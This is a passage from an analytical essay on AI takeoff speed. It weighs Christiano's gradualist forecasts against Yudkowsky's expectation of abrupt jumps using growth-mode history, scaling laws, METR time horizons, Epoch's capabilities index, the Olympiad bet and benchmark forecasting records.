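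Gradualists reply that a new process usually starts small beside the old one, so it first makes the existing trend steeper. Companies are handing research to AI task by task, and a forecaster who keeps measuring the rate of progress should see it rise before the handover is complete. The record of past technologies only partly supports this argument. In nearly all the trends where AI Impacts found a sharp change of pace, such a change coincided with a jump, so the faster trend often gave no advance warning.

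### Foraging, farming and industry

Hanson, who defended the outside view against Yudkowsky, had already used it to forecast an abrupt change. *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson 1998) described economic history as a sequence of growth modes, each with its own steady doubling time. The table gives his estimates, rounded.

| Growth mode | World output doubled about every | Speed-up over the previous mode |
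|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 220,000 years | – |
| Farming | 900 years | 240-fold |
| Industry | 15 years | 60-fold |

Output grew more than fiftyfold in the two centuries after 1800, while the farming trend would have predicted growth of about 17%. If the next growth mode sped growth up by a similar factor to the last two, output would double every three weeks to three months. In 1998 Hanson gave a wider range for the doubling time, from one month to four years, and thought the change might come within about fifty years. A later version of his analysis put the new doubling time in weeks.

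So a reference class of regime changes predicts an abrupt change, and the outside view need not favor smoothness. But Hanson's range includes both slow and fast takeoffs by Christiano's test. Takeoff would be slow if output began to double every four years and never went faster. It would be fast if a new sector doubled every month without depending on the rest of the economy, because the sector would grow from 1% of the old economy's size to equal it in under seven months. The speed of the transition depends heavily on whether the new sector replaces the old economy or needs it. Hanson found that farming largely replaced foraging, which made the transition sharp, while industry grew alongside farming and the transition was smoother.

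Three growth modes provide only two transitions from which to predict a third. The standard formula for predicting a third value from two, applied to the speed-ups in the table, gives a central estimate of six weeks for the next doubling time. But its 90% range runs from half an hour to about 270 years, which includes growth far slower than today's. Hanson's much narrower range depends on his judgment that the next transition will resemble the last two.

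The cases also include only changes that transformed growth. They leave out writing, printing and computers, which changed how people worked without producing a new growth mode of their own. The cases can therefore suggest how large a transition would be if AI caused one, but not whether AI will cause one.

Some researchers doubt that the modes are real. An essay from the funder Open Philanthropy describes growth as super-exponential, meaning that the economy has, on average, doubled faster as it has grown. The industrial revolution would then be a steep part of one accelerating curve. This fits the fact that several European countries had been growing richer for centuries beforehand. Defenders of separate modes answer that industry brought cities, smaller families and new forms of government at about the same time, which a single smooth curve doesn't explain. The data are too poor to show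 which view is right, because many figures for the years before 1500 are guesses, some based on the theories being tested. Under either view, a forecast that extended the latest growth rate would have been badly wrong at least once.

### Smooth loss and sudden abilities

The steadiest trends in AI are in how well language models predict text. A model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next token, on average. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that loss falls along a predictable curve, called a scaling law, as developers add computing power, data and parameters. In their data, each tenfold increase in computing power cut the loss by about 11%, and the pattern held over many such increases.

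A smooth average can hide an abrupt change in one of its parts. Suppose one token in a thousand requires arithmetic, and the probability a model gives the right token in those cases rises from 10% to 90%. The model's loss on those tokens, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, falls by 2.2. Its average loss over all tokens falls by only 0.0022. If that average was about 2, learning arithmetic reduced it by about a tenth of a percent.

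In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues collected examples of abilities that appeared only in larger models, which they called emergent abilities. On tests of simple arithmetic, for instance, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until they reached about 13 billion parameters, then improved sharply. Extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted this, and people who expected thresholds welcomed it as evidence.

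Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in 2023 that most of the sudden jumps in language models' abilities came from how researchers scored the tests. Suppose an answer has five digits and earns a point only if all five are right. A model that gets each digit right 50% of the time scores 3%, one at 70% scores 17%, and one at 90% scores 59%. Steady improvement on each digit therefore looks like a sudden jump in ability. They found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on one large collection of tests appeared under two scoring methods, and they produced similar jumps in image-recognition networks by choosing a strict enough scoring method.

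Later findings supported parts of both accounts. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported that models did no better than chance on some tasks until their loss fell below a particular level, even when the scoring gave partial credit. The same year, Charlie Snell and colleagues trained small models directly on a task, which made the ability appear at a smaller scale. They could use the size of that shift to predict a jump in models trained with up to four times as much computing power.

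So a forecaster who has the right measure in advance can foresee some apparent jumps, as Fermi did by plotting R²/A. But a jump can still matter even if someone finds a smoother measure afterward. A program with one wrong character may not run, and a user who needs a working program cares about the all-or-nothing score.

### METR's time horizons

METR's time horizon measures AI against human working time. Its researchers collect tasks, mostly in software, and time skilled people doing them or estimate how long they would take. They then run each model on every task several times and fit a curve:

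P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for a task, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon and β sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is 12 hours and β is 0.6, the model succeeds on half of 12-hour tasks, 80% of 72-minute tasks and 20% of 120-hour tasks.

The first version, published in March 2025, used 170 tasks and showed that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) released a version in January 2026 with 228 tasks, including 31 that would take a person at least eight hours, up from 14 in the first version.

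| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year at the new rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 onwards | 165 days | 131 days | 7-fold |
| 2024 onwards | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The top row changed little, partly because METR carried over its old estimates for the earliest models. In the other rows, both sets of tasks point to faster recent progress, but the measured rate depends on the tasks. The new set lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the line between them steeper.

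Some of the acceleration may also come from the time-horizon scale itself. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. The best models passed through the 2-to-30-minute range mostly in 2024, when the trend seemed to steepen.

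Time horizons kept growing quickly afterward, though. On the old tasks, the horizon rose from 39 minutes for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024 to 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, which implies a doubling about every four months. Two models are weak evidence of a trend, but this rise took place on the harder part of the scale.

The rate of growth is more certain than any single model's horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human completion times and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. Individual horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could still change if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, because those tasks would then look shorter than they are.

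The difficulties are greatest for the best models, which can already do nearly all the test tasks. METR estimated a 12-hour horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, with a 95% interval from about 5 to 66 hours. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, METR's David Rein stressed that warnings about noise in the figure were meant seriously.

In March, METR (2026) tried other ways to calculate the figure. Leaving out tasks that were publicly available online cut it to about 7 hours, mainly because Opus 4.6 had done very well on a handful of public machine-learning tasks. Another experiment counted the model as passing every task shorter than 15 minutes, although it had actually failed a few. This lowered its horizon from 12 hours to 9, because the fitted curve no longer had to account for those failures. Since the estimate can fall when the model does better, it is a poor guide to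 whether the model is above trend.

Horizons also vary widely between kinds of work, according to a list of the method's limits that METR (2026) published in January. They were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer by sight than for software tasks. METR explains why horizons can't keep doubling at a steady rate forever if AGI is possible. An AI that could do any task a person can, however long, would have an infinite horizon, so growth would have to speed up before then, though nobody knows how sharply. In the AI Futures Model, changing one setting for this speed-up can move the arrival of an automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

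*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, covered abilities relevant to AI research. It added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse where success required judgment. METR's staff found that none of the evaluations models designed for them were useful, and models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. If choosing research directions is more like these tasks than like programming, the steepest trends overstate how close AI is to taking over research.

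### A break in Epoch AI's index

Epoch AI looked for a change of pace in its Capabilities Index by fitting two straight lines, joined at a breakpoint, to scores up to December 2025. The best fit put the break in April 2024, when progress rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. The 90% range for the speed-up was 1.3 to 3.1 times, and the range for the date was March 2023 to August 2024.

Epoch linked the change to reasoning models, but OpenAI released the first of these in September 2024, after that range ended. The fitting method may explain the mismatch. It uses two lines that have to meet, so it can't represent a jump, and a sudden rise in September would push the estimated break to an earlier date.

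Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) compared eight kinds of curve, including lines that need not meet, by fitting each to early data and checking how well it predicted later scores. On three of four measures, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best overall. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well on each measure, so the researchers couldn't establish an exact rate.

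The fourth measure, WeirdML, is a coding test that gives models five attempts and no outside tools. It showed no acceleration, though it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The three measures that showed acceleration focus heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers and developers can train models on the results. These three may share a bias, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

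Using scores up to September 2026, Epoch AI found that the best reasoning models had gained 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. When OpenAI released the reasoning model o1-mini on 12 September 2024, Epoch's fitted line for reasoning models was at 137.3 and its line for non-reasoning models was at 132.6. That initial jump of 4.7 points equals about nine months of progress at the non-reasoning rate.

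This is probably the best-measured regime change in recent AI, and it fits the gradualist reply fairly well. The jump was far below the ten years of progress that AI Impacts required, and most of the effect came from a faster trend afterward. Yudkowsky could answer that teaching models to reason at length is a small change compared with having AI redesign AI.

The pace may have changed again since Epoch's break. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and Mowshowitz explains that "before" means March 2024 to October 2025. Almost all of that period comes after Epoch's break, so if both findings are right, the pace has doubled twice in about two years.

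Anthropic's safety policy has its own test for such a change. According to Cotra, the company meets the threshold if progress is twice as fast as its fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks METR's report shows that it already had.

The second speed-up is hard to see in Epoch's scores for public models. The record rose from 150.3 in October 2025 to 162.5 in June 2026, or 18 points a year, compared with 13 points a year over the previous thirteen months. But no model had beaten the June record by 1 September, and the rate falls to 13.5 points a year when measured to that date.

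### How long a break takes to show

Suppose a horizon has been doubling every seven months and starts doubling every four months. The table shows how much it grows at each rate.

| Months after the break | Growth at the old rate | Growth at the new rate | New divided by old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.3-fold | 1.7-fold | 1.25 |
| 6 | 1.8-fold | 2.8-fold | 1.6 |
| 12 | 3.3-fold | 8-fold | 2.4 |
| 24 | 11-fold | 64-fold | 5.9 |

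METR's error bars for a single model have usually been about a factor of two in each direction. The two paths don't differ by that much until more than nine months after the break. Testing several models narrows the uncertainty only somewhat, because they all attempt the same tasks.

In March 2025, METR found that steady exponential growth fitted its data much better than an accelerating curve, although by Epoch's dating progress had already been on the faster path for almost a year. Ten months later, in January 2026, Cotra was still unsure whether the pace had really increased. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls that the long-run trend implied a horizon of just under 20 hours by the end of 2026, and that she raised her forecast only to 24 hours because of this uncertainty.

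The jump from reasoning models was also easy to miss at first. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6, within the 90% range of about 127 to 138 that Epoch's trend line for non-reasoning models gives for its release date. Three months later, o1 scored 142.7, clearly above the range. Even this comparison uses a line that Epoch fitted in hindsight.

A larger break would show sooner but leave less time to respond. If the doubling time fell from seven months to one, after five weeks the horizon would be twice as long as the old trend predicted, and after six months it would have grown 64-fold. Developers usually release major models months apart, so outsiders might have only one or two new data points by then. Watching for a faster trend is a reasonable plan for changes like the one in 2024, but would give little protection against the kind Yudkowsky expects. People with access to unreleased models would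 have a better chance of seeing such a change.

### High scores on new tests

Some recent gains look much more abrupt than anything on these charts. ARC-AGI-3 puts an AI into game-like worlds without instructions, and it must work out the rules and the goal. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every world and the best models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, so almost 30 points depended on the software around the model.

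The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do, and measures how often the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. When Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

Neither result counts as a discontinuity under AI Impacts' definition, because the tests had no earlier trend to depart from. Scores on new tests also tend to start near zero by design. METR acknowledges in its January list that most benchmark developers, including METR, choose tasks that models can't yet do but might manage within a year or two. When developers predict this correctly, scores rise sharply.

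Percentage scores exaggerate how abrupt the change was. On the Remote Labor Index, the odds of success (successes divided by failures) rose about 27-fold in thirteen months, doubling roughly every 2.7 months. If the odds had always risen at that rate, the score a year before the test appeared would have been about 0.1%, which would probably have shown up as zero on a test with a few hundred projects. Steady improvement in the odds would thus have looked like years of failure followed by a rapid climb. The climb was also less sudden than the two headline scores suggest, since Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each had an intermediate score of about 21%.

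This shows only that the scores could have come from a smooth process. Running older models on the new tests wouldn't do much to show whether they did, because nearly all of those models would score close to zero. A measure that gives partial credit would be more informative. Mazeika and colleagues used one for the Remote Labor Index. They ranked agents by judging which of two AI-made results was better, and newer agents ranked higher even though almost all their work fell short of the professionals'. But a client can't use an architectural drawing that is only mostly finished, so the share of finished projects is the better guide to when AI starts to replace freelancers.

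## How each method's forecasts have fared since 2021

The fairest test of the two methods is how well they predicted events. Christiano and Yudkowsky made most of their forecasts in their 2021 conversations. They found only one question that would be settled within a few years and on which their probabilities clearly differed.

### The Olympiad bet

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest in which school students try to solve six problems. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would win a gold medal in at least one year from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky, after less research, had said at least 16%, which Christiano recorded as exactly 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of those years, but Yudkowsky did not give a figure for this.

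In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Math Olympiad. Both scored 35 out of 42, the minimum for gold. Christiano and Yudkowsky had sometimes described their bet as covering AI up to the end of 2025 and sometimes as covering only AI built before the contest. Christiano asked for the stricter reading in a comment copied to *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a prediction market on the bet. The market resolved to yes, and Christiano confirmed the result.

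A standard way to score such a bet is to compare the probabilities that each person gave to what happened:

log₂(0.16 / 0.08) = 1 bit in Yudkowsky's favor

If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have gained log₂(0.92 / 0.84), or about an eighth of a bit. Yudkowsky instead gained one bit, which doubles the odds in his favor. Someone who had thought Christiano four times as likely as Yudkowsky to have the better approach would now think him only twice as likely. Christiano first endorsed an adjustment of that size, then decided it was too much to ask of readers, because both forecasts came from a few hours' thought. Yudkowsky had also put 84% on no AI winning gold.

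Christiano's 4% forecast held up, though narrowly. In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved problem 6, which is usually the hardest. But Christiano's forecast included a rule that used problem 3 instead if problem 3 was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra, as in 2024. AlphaProof didn't solve problem 3. In 2025 the rule selected problem 6, which neither gold-winning model solved.

He had also written that a gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and of a hard takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%. But he said the bet would reveal little about trend extrapolation, because AI theorem proving had almost no trend to extrapolate, or about crowded fields, because few people had invested in theorem proving.

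### Why the gold medal said little about jumps

Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the problems that year gave AI little chance to show anything new. Evan Chen, who coaches the American team, rates the difficulty of Olympiad problems on a scale where 5 is easy and 50 is "brutal". A typical contest has two easy, two medium and two hard problems. In 2025 he rated five problems 25 or lower and the sixth 50.

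Earlier systems could already solve problems as hard as those five. Google's Deep Think had solved one rated 30 from an American contest, and AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 in 2024. Gemini 2.5 Pro, released before the 2025 Olympiad, solved the problem rated 25 when allowed several attempts. Epoch AI credits the gold-winning models mainly with reliability, since each could submit only once and produced five proofs without a logical gap.

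This suggests that the ability had arrived in pieces over the previous year, but it doesn't cancel Yudkowsky's bit, because the bet was about what AI could do by 2025, and nobody in 2021 knew about Deep Think or AlphaProof. Christiano had expected some luck to be involved. He wrote in 2022 that one of the four contests would probably suit machines, and that this possibility accounted for most of his 8%.

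The yearly scores also look gradual. Google's systems earned 28 points in 2024, though they took longer than the rules allow, and the best models earned 35 in 2025. *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reported that a model from the Chinese company RedNote earned all 42 in July 2026. Huawei also announced a perfect score, according to InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026), while only seven of the 666 human contestants earned one. But each yearly gain of seven points amounts to one problem, and three scores from contests of uneven difficulty can't rule out a jump. The medal was mainly a test of how fast AI would improve, and both men had expected slower progress.

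### Tournaments and crowds

Other forecasters also underestimated how fast AI would progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for subject experts and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records of forecasting world events. In 2025 it checked what probabilities they had assigned to AI results that were achieved by the middle of that year.

| Result | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
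|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (problems from school competitions) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold medal at the Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress in every case. On the Olympiad question, Christiano's forecast of 8% scored 1.8 bits better than the superforecasters' forecast, and Yudkowsky's 16% scored 2.8 bits better. The subject experts did slightly better than Christiano but worse than Yudkowsky. Christiano had said in 2021 that he expected to outperform superforecasters on most questions about machine learning.

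In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts for four benchmarks from the forecasting company Hypermind. The table shows the crowd's central forecasts for June 2022.

| Benchmark | Forecast | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | 37.6 points too low |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | 10.4 points too low |
| Recognizing actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% | 2.3 points too low |
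| Recognizing images that someone has altered to fool the model | 70.4% | 66.6% | 3.8 points too high |

Two of the four results fell outside the crowd's 90% ranges. The most revealing error was on MATH, where the crowd had expected a score of 52% in June 2025. AI reached roughly that score about three years early, less than a year after the forecast. Alexander Wei, a student of Steinhardt's who later led OpenAI's Olympiad effort, predicted in 2021 that the score would be 30% in July 2025, and he thought everyone else was too optimistic.

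These forecasts were judgments, but mechanical extrapolation did even worse on MATH. In 2021, the benchmark's creators calculated that a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters to reach 40% if scores kept rising with model size at the rate they had seen. Google's Minerva passed 50% the following year with 540 billion parameters. The extrapolation accounted only for increases in model size, whereas Minerva's developers also trained it on a large collection of mathematical writing, had it write out its reasoning, and took the most common of many answers.

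Yudkowsky missed an opportunity in September 2021, when Cotra asked why he wouldn't bet that the MATH benchmark, or a group of similar benchmarks, would break upwards from its trend sooner than Christiano expected. He replied that he would first want to know that Christiano's default forecast differed from his own. Christiano said he would judge how scores improved with model size, and allow for scores on hard problems staying flat for a while before rising. Christiano never gave a number, so nobody can score his forecast, but a bet on an upward break would very probably have won within a year. Cotra and Christiano had both said that a large break in the relation between model size and performance would count in Yudkowsky's favor.

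Forecasters can learn from errors that are all in the same direction. In a second round of forecasts, for June 2023, Steinhardt and the forecasting site Metaculus were well calibrated, while Hypermind's crowd again underestimated progress.

### Coding tools, investment and chips

Christiano predicted in September 2021 that coding assistants would start out nearly useless and improve steadily. He guessed that Codex would quickly reach revenue of somewhat less than $10 million a year and then double annually. Starting from $10 million in 2022, that would mean $160 million in 2026. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that its programming agent, Claude Code, had reached annualized revenue of $2.5 billion nine months after its general release. That single product earned about sixteen times the projected amount, which implies a doubling every six months from the same starting point.

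He was right that coding tools would become valuable by improving over several years, since developers were already paying for weaker assistants in 2022. But the rise was much steeper than his "doubling every year" suggests. Yudkowsky had said that if he bet on any product's income jumping, he would choose one in a lightly regulated industry, such as Codex. He thought he would be hard to persuade to bet at all, and he never did make that bet.

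Christiano's forecast of investment has done better. He estimated that the world was spending about $10 billion a year on AI research and $100 billion on hardware research, and expected the total to reach trillions before AI transformed the world. Yudkowsky said this sounded "pretty darn prohibited" by his model. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent about $400 billion on capital investments in 2025, much of it on AI data centers, and early in 2026 they planned to invest about $650 billion that year. These figures include buildings and equipment, so they aren't directly comparable with Christiano's, but spending has clearly moved towards trillions.

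Yudkowsky, who rarely named thresholds, said that if spending on a particular AGI project passed $50 billion, an outside observer should start to think the world looked a little more like Christiano's. If it approached $10 trillion, the observer should favor Christiano's view by perhaps 20 to 1. In January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on data centers over four years. It's debatable whether a group of data centers counts as one project, and the spending was only planned, but the scale is far closer to what Christiano expected.

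His forecast about Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used for AI, was wrong. He thought Nvidia was charging about ten times what its chips cost to make, that Google was catching up fast, and that competition would bring prices down. He expected Nvidia's shares to do worse than those of other companies exposed to AI, and suggested comparing them with shares in TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips. By the end of 2025, Nvidia's shares had risen about eightfold and TSMC's about two and a half times. Nvidia's gross margin rose from 65% in the financial year that ended in January 2022 to 75% three years later, which means it went from charging about $2.90 for every dollar of production cost to charging $4.

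Google did become a serious rival to Nvidia, and in October 2025 Anthropic arranged to use up to a million Google chips. But demand grew so fast that Nvidia could keep its prices high. Christiano had reasoned that large profits attract competitors, which is also part of his argument for gradual AI progress. Competitors took longer than he expected to erode Nvidia's advantage, even with enormous sums at stake. This gives some support to Yudkowsky, who had asked how such a large markup could survive in the efficient world Christiano described.

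### Translation and self-driving cars

In November 2021 Yudkowsky asked whether he could hire an artist in 2024 who spoke no English and talk with them almost seamlessly through a machine translator. Christiano gave his median forecast on the spot and warned that it would be easy to beat.

| Christiano's forecast for 2024 | What had happened by the end of that year |
|---|---|
| Real-time text translation as good as a fairly skilled bilingual person typing quickly | Correct for widely spoken languages |
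| Probably voice translation too, with more delay and at higher cost | Correct: OpenAI showed GPT-4o interpreting between English and Italian in May |
| Not part of ordinary video calls | Mostly correct: Google Meet had translated captions, but added translated speech only in 2025 |
| Google well ahead of its competitors | Wrong: human judges ranked Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet among the best systems in nine of eleven language pairs |
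| About one cent a word | Far too high: GPT-4o cost about 0.003 cents a word |

He also expected the method to be "boring", a large language model with further training on translations. Yudkowsky expected good translation for a more theoretical reason. He thought GPT-3 must already understand text well enough to translate it, and that researchers just hadn't learned how to use that understanding. General-purpose models did become excellent translators, so both lines of reasoning led to the right answer. On price, a gradualist was again right about the direction but badly wrong about the amount.

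In the same conversation Christiano gave a one in three chance that Tesla would have full self-driving in 2024. If it didn't, he gave a 10% chance that its rival Waymo would be operating in about half of the big American cities. His figures implied a 60% chance that neither would happen, and neither did. Tesla's drivers still had to supervise their cars at the end of 2024, and Waymo served the public in only a few cities.

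In September, Yudkowsky had also used self-driving cars as an example of how abruptly the world might end. He imagined that the company about to end the world would be able to build a true self-driving car, but that everyone would die a few years before regulators approved it for sale. Christiano thought such cars would very likely be in wide use before the world ended. By February 2026, Waymo was giving more than 400,000 paid rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. Yudkowsky's example has therefore failed if robotaxis count as true self-driving cars, but not if people must be able to buy the car and use it anywhere.

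### Yudkowsky's forecasts

Yudkowsky gave few numbers, because he claimed to know little about the period before the end of the world. On most near-term questions he would use the same standard techniques as a superforecaster, so a bet on them wouldn't test his theory. He also didn't think it was worth his time to prove himself by learning to beat specialists in their own fields. He and Christiano looked for an event that he considered very unlikely and Christiano didn't, but they found none that would be settled before the world ended.

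One of his statements that can still be checked is that regulation and institutional inertia would keep AI out of most of the economy. He could perhaps see neural networks becoming as common by 2035 as computers were in 1995 or 2005, if the world lasted that long. About a billion people used the internet in 2005, and OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users of ChatGPT alone in October 2025. People adopted AI about ten years sooner than he had imagined, mostly in uses that need no official approval. He had allowed for such exceptions, which makes his forecast hard to refute, but he had not expected them to become so large so soon.

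He also predicted that AI would take less and less time to go from competence at a task to surpassing the best humans, as he thought it had between chess and Go. Chess programs entered amateur tournaments in 1967 and beat the world champion in 1997. Go programs went from strong amateur play to beating Lee Sedol in about four years. In mathematics, AI went from scoring 28 points at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2024 to solving the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, a little over two years later. These cases fit his prediction, though the fit depends on which level counts as competent, and self-driving cars have taken far longer.

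Christiano had predicted that AI would pass through the human range slowly, but he meant over years rather than weeks, and he agreed that it would take less than the decades needed in chess. AI's progress in mathematics therefore doesn't favor either his view or Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky anticipated this in 2021, when he worried that someone would collect data showing that AI was taking less time to cross the human range, and that he and Christiano would both say they had predicted it, Christiano from the trend.

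Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed more clearly about what it would take to improve on GPT-3. Both expected later models to seem to really understand what was going on. Christiano thought developers could achieve this by adding layers and perhaps changing what they trained the model to do. Yudkowsky expected a large innovation in the network's architecture to come first.

The evidence so far favors Christiano. DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 from the same network as its ordinary model V3 by rewarding correct answers, which changed the training goal but not the architecture. Both models use a "mixture of experts", in which only part of the network processes each token, and Yudkowsky had leaned towards calling that a small change. Companies keep the designs of their strongest models secret, so one of them may have made a larger innovation without announcing it. Yudkowsky could also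 argue that today's models still lack the deeper kind of generality he had in mind.

### World output and the four-year test

World output has grown by roughly 3.3% a year since 2021, according to the International Monetary Fund, or about 14% in total from 2021 to 2025, which is far short of doubling in four years. In September 2021 Christiano also thought it very likely that output would grow by 10% in some year before any catastrophe. Yudkowsky said he would want to exclude a rebound from the pandemic, which was sensible because output grew by more than 6% in 2021 after shrinking the year before. Even with that rebound, no year has come near 10%.

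Ordinary economic growth so far doesn't favor either man's view, because both expected it to continue until late in the process. But Christiano named several things he thought would not happen before a four-year doubling of output, including AI that could, without human help, carry out the kind of machine learning experiments people did in 2020. AI agents can now do many such experiments, and OpenAI's agents complete, without help, almost half of the two-to-four-hour research tasks they are given. Christiano allowed for such things to happen at the beginning of the doubling, so his forecast has not strictly failed, and it would be correct if output began growing by about 19% a year very soon.

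He had also said that AI that looked very smart but added little value would make him think he was living in Yudkowsky's world. The present fits that description only in part. AI has solved famous mathematical problems while world output has stayed on its earlier trend, but companies and individuals are paying a great deal for AI.

In 2023 Christiano proposed a test of how much such revenue should shift the odds between a fast and a slow takeoff. OpenAI's revenue reached a rate of more than $20 billion a year in 2025, and Anthropic's reached $14 billion in February 2026. Under the test's assumptions, revenue had about a 41% chance of reaching their combined $34 billion if takeoff is fast, so passing that level multiplies the odds of a slow takeoff by about 2.4. Someone who followed Christiano's other rule and raised their probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50% after the Olympiad would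 then lower it to about 29%. By the standards he set in advance, the two best-known pieces of evidence therefore almost cancel out. Anyone who shares Byrnes's objection to the revenue test would skip the revenue adjustment and stay at 50%.

### Errors of pace and errors about jumps

Most of the large errors were about pace. Steinhardt's crowd, the superforecasters, the experts and both parties to the Olympiad bet all expected AI to improve more slowly than it did, and Christiano underestimated how fast coding revenue would grow. *AI 2027*, a semi-mechanistic forecast, has come closer, though AI research is accelerating about five months ahead of its predictions. These errors don't show that theory is the better method, because a forecaster can underestimate a growth rate and still be right that progress will be smooth. But predictions of gradual change often came with dates that were too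 late to plan around safely.

There is less evidence of actual jumps. The leap on MATH in 2022 equaled about three years of the progress forecasters had expected, and METR's time horizons have grown along a steepening curve without a break of that size. Nothing since 2021 resembles the ten-year jumps that AI Impacts counted, let alone a move from weak AI to superintelligence within weeks. Christiano's view made this outcome only somewhat more likely than Yudkowsky's did, because Yudkowsky expected the decisive jump to come at the end.

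These forecasts also provide less evidence than their number suggests. Results on the Olympiad, MATH and several of the other benchmarks improved partly because developers trained models to reason step by step. Someone who underestimated that development would have underestimated progress on all of them, so these results are closer to one or two independent tests than to half a dozen. The Forecasting Research Institute found no clear link between people's accuracy on its short-term questions and how much long-term risk they saw, so a good record so far is a weak guide to whose views on takeoff to trust.

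A few of the old forecasts are still open. Yudkowsky said that no AI would pass a full Turing test before the end of the world. He meant a test with skilled judges who learn from experience how to catch an AI. In a much easier test that Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran in 2025, people who talked to GPT-4.5 and to another person for five minutes picked the AI as the human 73% of the time. Yudkowsky also has a bet with the economist Bryan Caplan that AI will have wiped out humanity by 1 January 2030. Caplan paid him in advance because Yudkowsky could not collect if he won.
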